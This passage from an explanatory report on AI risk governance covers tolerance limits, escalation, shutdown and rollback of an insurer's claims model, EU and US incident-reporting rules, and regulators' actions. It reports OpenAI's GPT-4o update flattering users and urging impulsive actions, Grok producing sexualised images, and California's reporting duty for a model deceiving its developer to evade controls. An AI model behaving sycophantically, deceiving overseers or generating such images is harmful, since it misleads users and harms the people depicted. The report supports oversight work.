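| Allow 440 for two months while hiring checkers | 440, then 400 | 80 wrongful decisions above the limit |
| Raise the class limit to 450 | 440 | Nobody is any safer |

Fairness between the four departments is a reason for equal cuts, but it matters little to customers. Reducing refund errors is the cheapest way to bring the total down to 400. However, a wrongly refused refund may cost someone $30, while a wrongful cancellation can leave a family uninsured when their house burns down. If the board considers a wrongful cancellation ten times as bad, spending $300 to prevent one does as much good as preventing ten refund errors, whereas the same money spent on refunds prevents only six. Reducing cancellation errors would therefore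 do more good per dollar, even though it looks like the most expensive way to comply with a limit that counts every error equally.

Stopping a model is the fastest option, but if staff made 130 wrongful cancellations a month, the total would rise to 460. Reducing cancellation errors is probably the best choice, with a short exception while the company hires checkers. If the board cannot afford $12,000 a month, it could split the reduction between cancellations and refunds.

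It should also correct the limits. Giving each system a limit of 100 would keep the total at or below 400 as long as all four complied. But it would also cause unnecessary alarms, for example when one system made 110 errors and the other three made 50 each, for a total of 260. Keeping the limits at 150 avoids this, but then someone has to add up the four figures every month and report the total to the board. This is more flexible, but more likely to fail unnoticed if that person leaves.

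### Effective challenge in banking

An executive who receives a warning also needs to know whether to believe the explanation that comes with it. American banks have a long-established principle for this called "effective challenge", which means critical review by people able to find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. It was a central principle of SR 11-7, the guidance on the risks of relying on models that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

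On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which retains effective challenge. The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to bring about changes. At the insurer, a junior statistician might understand the model and have no stake in it, but nobody would have to listen. The head of claims has knowledge and influence, but approved the model and benefits from its savings. The insurer might need to pair the statistician with the chief risk officer, who could take an objection to the board.

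The revised guidance is important in banking, but its force is limited. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This means banks don't have to create departments for show, but it may also make it easier for them to give the job to a developer's close colleagues. The guidance does warn about conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between a model's developers and its validators.

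The guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It applies to a model that turns a loan application into a score, but not to a language model that answers customers or an agent that handles the application from start to finish. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains the exclusion by calling generative and agentic systems "novel and rapidly evolving", and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these systems are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance.

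PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for new guidance. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "Super Intelligence", including agents, in activities such as credit decisions and fraud detection. It has sections on extending model risk management and on internal audit and independent challenge. Examiners can now use it for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. None of this applies to insurers, but they could borrow the idea.

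### How escalation fails

People ignore alarms when most of them are false. Suppose the insurer tracks 40 indicators, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm in any month. It would get about 19 false alarms a year. If the indicators also detected two real faults that year, a manager who dismissed every alarm would be right about 90% of the time. The manager's scepticism would be reasonable, but the manager would miss both faults.

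The insurer could require a second, independent sample before escalating. False alarms would fall to fewer than one a year, because the chance of both samples giving a false alarm is 0.16% (4% of 4%). But if each sample has an 86% chance of detecting a real fault, the chance that both detect it is 74%. A larger second sample would miss fewer real faults. For serious harms, it would be safer to tell the chief operating officer about the first alarm and use the second sample to decide what to do. Whoever closes an alarm should also have to record the reason, so that a later reviewer can see whether the same explanation, such as "seasonal variation", has been given month after month.

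The person who runs a system usually gets the warning first and explains it to everyone else, but may not judge it impartially. After two years of persuading colleagues that the model works, the head of claims may honestly believe that 140 wrongful denials reflect a difficult month. MEASURE 1.3 in the NIST framework calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. This helps, but a head of claims who did not develop the system could still qualify as an internal expert. The insurer should send every warning to the chief risk officer and the head of claims at the same time. The head of claims would still lead any investigation but could no longer decide alone that none was needed.

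The 2023 guidance from NIST allows an organisation to raise its tolerance where neither safeguards nor insurance can bring a risk within its limit, even though this can end a breach without reducing the risk. The system's owner may then negotiate with more senior managers, who can grant an exception, adjust the tolerance or impose stricter requirements. If no affordable treatment makes the risk acceptable, the organisation must avoid it, perhaps by redesigning the system.

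Small exceptions can add up even when no single request looks alarming. If each of the larger insurer's four systems were allowed an extra 10 wrongful decisions every quarter, each limit would rise from 150 to 190 in a year, and the combined limit from 600 to 760. An exception should therefore expire on a fixed date, after which the old limit returns unless someone with authority renews it. The owner of the risk class also needs to see all current exceptions together, since a manager who approves one may not know about the other three.

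## Restricting, rolling back and shutting down a system

Suppose the insurer's next review finds 24 errors among 200 denials. That suggests 240 wrongful denials for the month, or 1.2% of claims, which is above the tolerance of 1%. The chief operating officer has been warned and has the authority to act. The planned response in the risk register is to stop the model from denying claims, but the officer could also choose a milder response, such as checking more decisions, or a stronger one, such as switching the model off.

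### When NIST says to stop

Most of the NIST framework describes outcomes that an organisation may choose to pursue. Its strongest instruction is in Section 1.2.3, on prioritising risks. If a system presents unacceptable negative risk, NIST says the organisation should halt development and deployment "in a safe manner" until it can manage the risk well enough.

NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk, which call for different kinds of evidence:

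- Significant negative impacts are imminent. The insurer would be in this position if it discovered on Thursday that an update due on Friday would deny every flood claim.
- Severe harms are actually occurring. Families whose houses have burned down might already be sleeping in their cars because the model refused their claims.
- Catastrophic risks are present. The harm need not have begun or even be close. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify before anyone had tried to use it that way.

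The list begins with "such as", so an organisation may find a risk unacceptable for other reasons, and it must decide what counts as significant, severe or catastrophic. The insurer's 1.2% is above its own limit, but whether the harm is severe depends largely on what the 240 people lost, such as suitcases or houses. In the same section, NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures are unavoidable and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources.

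The phrase "in a safe manner" matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. A driverless car, for example, should not shut down in the fast lane. To stop its system safely, the insurer would put undecided claims in a queue for staff. Otherwise, the claims might go untouched until a deadline passed and the claimants lost their right to payment. Under MEASURE 2.6, NIST expects an organisation to show before deployment that a system can fail safely, and to include response times for failures in its safety metrics.

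### MANAGE 2.3 and 2.4

MANAGE 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. In its playbook, NIST suggests checking that contingency processes exist for mission-critical systems, including a way to deactivate them. It also suggests that organisations "decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances", and repeats this advice for systems from outside suppliers. Taken literally, this would mean retiring the insurer's model at 1.01%, even if a repair that takes an afternoon could bring the rate back to 0.5%.

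The playbook is more flexible under MANAGE 2.4, the outcome on bypassing or deactivating a system. The removal can be temporary or permanent, and can apply to one component instead of the whole system. NIST lists five circumstances in which it may be necessary:

| Circumstance | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| The system reaches the end of its lifetime | The model's software no longer receives security updates |
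| Risks exceed tolerance thresholds | Wrongful denials reach 1.2% of claims |
| Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity | Staff would have to check 2,000 denials but have time for 500 |
| Feasible mitigation does not meet laws, norms or standards | The law requires a reason for each denial, and no available fix enables the model to give one |
| Monitoring detects an impending risk that the organisation cannot mitigate in time | A storm is two days away, and the model often misjudges storm damage |

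An organisation can therefore have grounds to stop a system that is still within its tolerance, as in the storm example. Under the capacity condition, a poorly staffed company may also have to stop sooner than a well-staffed one using the same model. This is reasonable because claimants are less safe when nobody has time to correct the model's mistakes.

The outcome itself refers to systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, which is an imperfect guide to harm. NIST acknowledges that such inconsistency does not always increase risk. A system can also cause harm while working as intended. For example, if an insurer designed a model to refuse doubtful claims in the hope that few people would appeal, its wrongful denials would be consistent with its intended use. The five circumstances are a better guide because most of them concern the risk itself.

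NIST also advises organisations to review their backup plans regularly and to work out what else a shutdown would affect. At the insurer, the finance department might use the model's output to predict next month's payments, and the fraud team might rely on its alerts. A company that buys its model can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still offers it. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems, so the company could reasonably require its supplier to keep the previous version available.

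Before changing anything, the organisation should preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Restoring an old version may overwrite the faulty one, and engineers might then be unable to reproduce the fault. The insurer should save a copy of the model and its settings, the claims as the model received them, and a record of who ordered what and when. It will also need those files to find the people the fault affected.

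### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act require

ISO/IEC 42001 does not list circumstances for shutting down a system, and nothing in clauses 7 to 10 or the Annex A controls sets a level of harm at which a system must stop. Under clause 10.2, a certified organisation must react to a nonconformity, take action to control and correct it as applicable, and deal with the consequences. ISO/IEC's guidance mentions a rollback plan and turning off features as possible parts of a plan for managing failures. It also suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. An organisation can leave out all of these measures without justifying the omission.

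The insurer can make the standard stricter for itself through its own documents, because the ISO/IEC definition of a requirement includes needs that an organisation has stated in writing. If the insurer writes in its register that the model stops denying claims at 200 wrongful denials, and the model is still denying them at 240, an auditor can record a clear failure. If it writes only that managers will consider their options at 200, the auditor has much less to object to. This gives a cautious compliance department a reason to write vague limits.

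The EU AI Act has firmer rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For example, a claims handler could reverse one denial, and the chief operating officer could stop all denials by halting the system. These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not specify when anyone has to use them.

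Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This makes the stop button more useful, because staff who expect to lose their jobs for pressing it are unlikely to do so. How to design a suitable stop function is still fairly unsettled. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

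The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers to act when they consider, or have reason to consider, that a high-risk system does not conform to the EU AI Act, so they cannot wait for conclusive proof. They must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing ones. A provider can repair a system instead of recalling it if the repair is adequate.

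Deployers have less choice, because Article 26(5) requires them to suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of Article 79, which covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. On a literal reading, having staff approve every denial would not be enough, because the insurer would still be using the model. Article 26(5) makes no exception for a system whose sudden suspension would do more harm than its errors. It has a special rule for financial institutions, but the European Commission text applies that rule to the monitoring duty and does not mention suspension.

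An insurer that used a model it had built itself would have to comply with all of these articles if they applied to it. As the provider, it could repair the model, but as the deployer, it might have to stop using the model in the meantime. The articles will not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027, and they will probably never apply to a model that only handles claims.

### From closer review to retirement

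An organisation can respond to a worsening risk by reviewing the system more closely, limiting its users or functions, requiring human approval, returning to an earlier version, suspending the system or retiring it. These responses are listed roughly from least to most severe, but the organisation need not try them in that order. A rollback may be faster and cheaper than human approval, and a serious enough danger justifies suspending the system immediately.

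Closer review is most useful when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is mild. The insurer found 24 errors in 200 denials, which puts wrongful denials at an estimated 1.2% of claims. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.7%, so the true rate might still be within tolerance, and a larger sample would help to determine whether it is. However, if the rate is 1.2%, each week of further study adds about 33 wrongful denials to the usual number. Review alone is therefore a better response to the warning value than to the stop value.

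Limits on users or functions work well when the harm is concentrated in a known area. NIST's playbook gives the examples of restricting an autonomous vehicle's speed and keeping illicit content out of recommendations for minors. It also suggests business rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts. The insurer could prevent its model from denying house claims, which would protect the people with the most to lose and keep the rest of the service running. However, this rule would not protect motorists if the fault also affected car claims.

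Human approval is practical when there are few enough decisions for people to check and each decision can wait for a reviewer. This is usually true of insurance claims, but not of card payments that a system screens in a fraction of a second. Reviewers also need enough information to disagree with the system, and time to use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Staff who see the model's decision before they open the file may just agree with it, so they should make their own decision first and then compare the two.

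A rollback is attractive when the trouble began with a recent update and the organisation has kept a version that worked. It will not help if the problem comes from a change outside the system. For example, if a court has ruled that insurers must pay for storm damage to garden walls, last year's claims model will refuse those claims too. An older version may also bring back faults that the update had fixed, including security flaws, so someone has to check what else the update changed.

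Suspension is appropriate when nobody understands the fault, when one more error could be disastrous, or when milder measures would take too long. Its main disadvantage is that people lose whatever the system was doing well. The insurer's model approves 18,000 claims a month, and switching it off would delay payments to those people too. A simple comparison shows whether suspension is worthwhile:

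net benefit of stopping = harm from the system − harm from the fallback

The fallback does harm through delays as well as errors, and when it replaces a system such as a heart-failure monitor, that harm could easily exceed the harm from the system itself.

Retiring a system makes sense when its fault cannot be fixed, it is obsolete or an alternative does the job better. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out systems safely and without increasing risks. Retiring a system does not undo its past decisions. Someone whose claim the model wrongly denied may still have the denial on file, which could raise the price of their next insurance policy.

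The harder a response is to reverse, the more evidence an organisation should want before choosing it. The insurer could hold its denial letters for two days on little more than a suspicion, since the worst result would be a short delay. It would need much stronger evidence to dismantle the model and dismiss the people who maintain it.

### The insurer's options at 1.2%

The officer now has to compare the options. Suppose staff need 15 minutes to decide a claim:

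all denials: 2,000 × 0.25 hours = 500 hours a month

all claims: 20,000 × 0.25 hours = 5,000 hours a month

The tenfold difference comes from the 18,000 approvals. Checking those would take 4,500 hours without preventing a single wrongful denial.

Staff do not have to catch every error among the denials to bring the rate back within tolerance:

wrongful denials = 240 × (1 − share caught)

They would have to catch 17% of the 240 errors to get down to the stop value of 200, 42% to get down to the warning value of 140, and 58% to return to the usual 100. If they caught 60%, as the insurer's ordinary checks do, 96 wrongful denials would remain. The 60% may be optimistic, because these errors have already passed the ordinary checks and are probably harder to spot.

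The table compares this option with others. Its figures are based on the assumptions that staff working without the model would wrongly deny 1% of claims, that a fifth of claims are for houses, and that house claims account for half of the model's 240 errors.

| Response | Staff time a month | Wrongful denials a month |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine 400 denials instead of 200, after the letters go out | 50 extra hours | 240 until someone corrects the fault |
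| Let staff decide all house claims | 1,000 hours | 160 |
| Let staff decide all denials before the letters go out | 500 hours | 96 if they catch 60% of errors |
| Return to the previous version | A few hours | 100 if the latest update caused the fault |
| Suspend the model | 5,000 hours | 200 |

Suspending the model, the most drastic option, would leave more than twice as many wrongful denials as having staff check only the model's denials, because staff would also wrongly deny some claims that the model would have approved. The best choice is probably to hold the denial letters at once and have staff decide those cases, as the register requires. If the trouble began with an update, the insurer should also restore the previous version and keep the human checks until a new sample shows that it is working.

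The insurer could save time by checking only the denials in which the model has the least confidence. Suppose 150 of the 240 errors are among the 500 lowest-confidence denials. Staff could check those 500 in 125 hours and, at a catch rate of 60%, prevent 90 wrongful denials. That would leave 150 wrongful denials, which is within the tolerance. But a model that misreads a form can be wrong with high confidence, so this shortcut is risky until the insurer knows what the fault is.

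### Why the fallback needs staff beforehand

The insurer can use the options in the table only if it has enough staff. If a full-time employee can spend 125 hours a month on claims, the insurer needs four people to decide the denials and 40 to decide all claims. These employees need to know the policies and have access to the files before the model fails.

Suppose the insurer has only four trained people but has to suspend the model completely. They can decide 2,000 claims a month while 20,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 18,000 a month. If recruiting and training more staff takes three months, 54,000 claims will be waiting when they start. A team of 40 could keep up with new claims but not reduce the backlog. A team of 50 could also clear 5,000 old claims a month, which would eliminate the backlog in almost 11 months. Some of the people waiting would have valid claims for uninhabitable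 houses.

Instead of paying 40 people to sit idle, the insurer could train employees in other departments, sign a contract with an outside claims firm and decide in advance which claims come first. Handling only house claims would take 1,000 hours a month, or eight people. The insurer could also pay small luggage claims without checking them, which would reduce the work considerably but let some fraud through. Such a rule should be temporary and preferably secret.

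The fallback should have some spare capacity, because the model may be most likely to fail when there are the most claims. A severe storm could bring in unfamiliar kinds of damage and double the number of claims in the same week. Checking all the denials would then take 1,000 hours a month, even if the model denied the same share of claims. New or out-of-practice staff would also take longer than 15 minutes per denial. If they needed half an hour, the total would be 2,000 hours, four times the original estimate.

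A written plan cannot show whether these people can do the work. Staff who have spent three years approving a model's decisions may have forgotten how to decide a claim without it. The insurer could switch the model off for one ordinary day every few months and have staff decide that day's roughly 670 claims. The exercise would take about 170 staff hours and would probably expose problems, such as expired passwords or missing forms, before an emergency did.

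Growth can make a complete shutdown impossible. At 400,000 claims a month, doing the model's work by hand would take 100,000 hours a month, or 800 full-time employees. Few insurers would keep that many people available, so the company should know before it expands that it is giving up this option. It would then need another fallback, such as an older version of the model that it maintains and tests regularly.

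### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an earlier version of its GPT-4o model to return to when an update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements.

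Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, had generally good results. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But people often like being flattered, so whether they like a model is a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific deployment test for sycophancy, and the A/B tests did not measure it in enough detail.

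Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because signals from users were positive, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

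OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Over the next two days it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly not meeting expectations. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

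OpenAI responded quickly by most standards. It sensibly began with the prompt change, a partial fix it could apply at once, and followed with the slower but more thorough rollback. Even so, more than three days passed between the start of the rollout and the first correction. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many of them may have used the faulty version. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it would have revealed the problem only if someone had looked beyond the approval ratings.

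Both accounts come from the company, and neither includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed. In the first, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts. In the fuller account, published within days, it disclosed those doubts and explained why it had released the update anyway.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or flaws in personality as reasons to block a release. Previously, the evaluations that could block a release had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

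The most important change is OpenAI's commitment to block a release over qualitative warnings even when the A/B results look good, which directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, so its managers could still dismiss the next vague warning as a matter of taste.

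## Reporting to regulators and affected people

OpenAI voluntarily explained its faulty GPT-4o update to the public within days. This was in the spring of 2025, when the EU AI Act's reporting duties did not yet apply and California had not passed its own. Laws in the EU and the United States now set deadlines for reporting the most serious AI failures, but they cover few companies. Leaving insurance law aside, the insurer whose model wrongly denied an estimated 240 claims in a month would probably not have to report under any of these laws.

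### Who must report, and by when

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines in days for these reports. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the Illinois threshold as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

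| Rule | Reportable events | Who reports, and to whom | Clock starts when | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | Immediately once a causal link is likely; at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each member state; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises |
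| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act |
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
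| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Large frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York's | Frontier developer, to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State enforcement; no private right to sue |

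The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A speaker quoted in WAND's *AI regulation* said the bill's provisions "closely mirror" New York's law.

California defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU code requires them to report a serious theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. California does require developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially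 greater catastrophic risk.

As of December 2026, only two of the five duties have any practical effect. California's has applied since 1 January 2026. The duty behind the EU code has applied since August 2025, and fines have been possible since August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

It is harder to say when Article 73 starts to bind anyone. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it as already applicable to high-risk systems in regulated products. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission took the view that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties that depend on that status bind nobody before then. The final amendments postponed almost all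 of Article 6, which makes the Commission's reading more convincing. On that reading, the first Article 73 reports cannot fall due before 2 December 2027.

Penalties for breaching Article 73 are also uneven. The Act's list of breaches that carry large fines omits Article 73, so each member state sets the penalty. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the latest amendments, some providers report to the AI Office instead. These are mainly companies that built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or whose system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office can fine them for breaching any applicable provision, and can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they delay complying with its orders.

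### What counts as serious

A provider has to decide quickly whether an event meets the EU definition, which is difficult because the definition is loose. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of its vague terms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to make them more precise. Under the draft, a failure counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in that form without it. Indirect causes also count, so a provider may still have to report a loan refusal based on a wrong score even if a bank clerk made the final decision. Harm from users' unexpected errors does not count.

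Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. If Article 73 covered the insurer, 240 wrongful denials scattered at random among its customers would probably not qualify. They might qualify if most of the customers affected belonged to one ethnic group, since the draft's examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The insurer could not tell from its overall error rate whether the denials were concentrated in one group, so it would have to break down the errors by group before the deadline.

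Other EU laws can narrow the duty or add to it. If an AI system is a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for deaths and injuries. Energy companies and other essential services may have to send their cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company should work out in advance which laws cover each of its systems, because a day is too short to do the legal research and write the report.

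### Telling the people affected

Article 73 does not require a provider to tell the people its system harmed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a victim might never see one. The voluntary texts go further. Control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a documented plan for communicating incidents to a system's users, and A.8.3 calls for a way for outsiders to report harm to the organisation. NIST's MANAGE 4.3 calls for communicating incidents and errors to relevant parties, including affected communities. NIST also advises organisations to share near misses with others that run similar systems, including events that Article 73 leaves out because nobody was hurt.

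Neither ISO/IEC nor NIST sets a deadline for reporting, though ISO/IEC's guidance tells organisations to find out what the law and their contracts require. The word "users" in A.8.4 is another weakness. The users of the insurer's model are arguably its claims staff, so a plan that never mentioned claimants might satisfy an auditor.

The insurer's sample identified only 24 of the estimated 240 people wrongly denied. To find the rest, staff would have to spend 450 hours reviewing the 1,800 denials outside the sample. The insurer could instead write to all 1,800 people, explain that the model had been making more mistakes than usual, and offer a fresh decision by a person. This would be quicker to start, but it would raise false hopes for nearly 1,600 people whose denials were correct. If half of the 1,800 accepted, the appeals staff, who can decide 300 cases a month, would need three months,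 so house claims should probably come first.

### One death, several deadlines

Suppose that in 2028 a European ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. The system puts a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and he dies. On day 1, the ambulance service and the system's provider learn of the death and suspect that the ranking caused it. On day 6, an investigation confirms that it did.

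Article 73 requires the provider to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after it becomes aware of the incident. The report is therefore due on day 1, or as soon afterwards as someone can write it. A provider that waited for confirmation and reported on day 6 would be late, even though it met the ten-day limit. The first report may be incomplete, so the provider could describe the call, the ranking and its suspicion, and explain the cause later.

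The ambulance service, as deployer, must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the ambulance service takes over the provider's reporting duties. The ten-day reporting period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so a provider that first hears from the deployer five days after the deployer became aware may have only five days left to report.

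If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may also have to report to the AI Office. The American laws could apply if the death resulted from a developer losing control of a frontier model, but they would not apply to a badly ranked call. The table uses the same days for the loss-of-control case.

| Report | Due |
|---|---|
| Ambulance service to provider | Day 2 |
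| Provider to national authority, under Article 73 | Day 1, with day 11 as the outer limit |
| Model developer to AI Office, under the code | Day 11, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Frontier developer to New York or Illinois | Day 4 if the clock starts with the suspicion, day 9 if it starts with the confirmation |
| Frontier developer to California | Day 16 or day 21, on the same basis |

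If the model still posed an imminent danger to life, the 24-hour deadlines in California and Illinois would come first. New York Governor Kathy Hochul said the state's 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident occurred, which suggests day 6. A developer that reports within 72 hours of its first suspicion will be on time under either reading.

The code also provides for a preliminary report, and California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. By day 11, few developers could provide everything that the code eventually requires from signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists these requirements, which include the chain of events, the model's part in it and a root cause analysis.

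### What a regulator can do next

After receiving an Article 73 report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. An authority that receives the report on day 1 should therefore act by day 8, but one that receives it on day 11 might not act until day 18. If the risk is serious and no milder measure would remove it, EU product law requires the authority to have the system withdrawn or recalled.

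The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out a more general procedure, which an authority can begin without an incident report. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which is at most 15 working days and may be shorter under other product laws. The provider also has its own duty to correct or withdraw a faulty system.

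If the company does not do enough in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in those states must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

The deadline of 15 working days is less strict than it sounds, because it starts only after the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no time limit. Article 79 also depends on the authority finding a breach, while Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Until the high-risk rules apply, an authority will have few breaches to find apart from prohibited practices and failures of transparency. For prohibited practices, the period for objections falls from three months to 30 days.

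### Regulators and Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, developed by the company xAI, posted sexualised images of women and in some cases children. The images were public, so regulators did not have to wait for a report from the company. The AI Act's enforcement procedures did not yet apply, and regulators used other laws.

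| Authority | Legal power | Action in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X on 8 January to keep documents about Grok and opened formal proceedings on 26 January |
| Indonesia | Power to block online services | Blocked Grok on 10 January and conditionally restored access on 1 February |
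| Malaysia | Power to block online services | Blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January |
| California's attorney general | State laws on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse images | Opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Opened an inquiry on 17 February |

The quickest result was a product change on 9 January, when X limited image generation to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images but did nothing for the people depicted. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but journalists still obtained sexualised images from Grok afterwards. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok while other authorities were still asking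 questions. The blocks also removed Grok's harmless functions, and both countries restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards.

The European investigations were slower because investigators had to establish what X had done to assess and reduce the risk before releasing the feature. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so it may also have had to report the images to the AI Office if they amounted to a serious incident. In January 2026, however, the Commission could not yet fine a provider for failing to report such an incident.

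The EU has since amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, lists this among the Act's prohibited practices, which carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover. If the same thing happened today, the case would probably go to the AI Office, because Grok is part of a very large online platform.

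### Whether to report early

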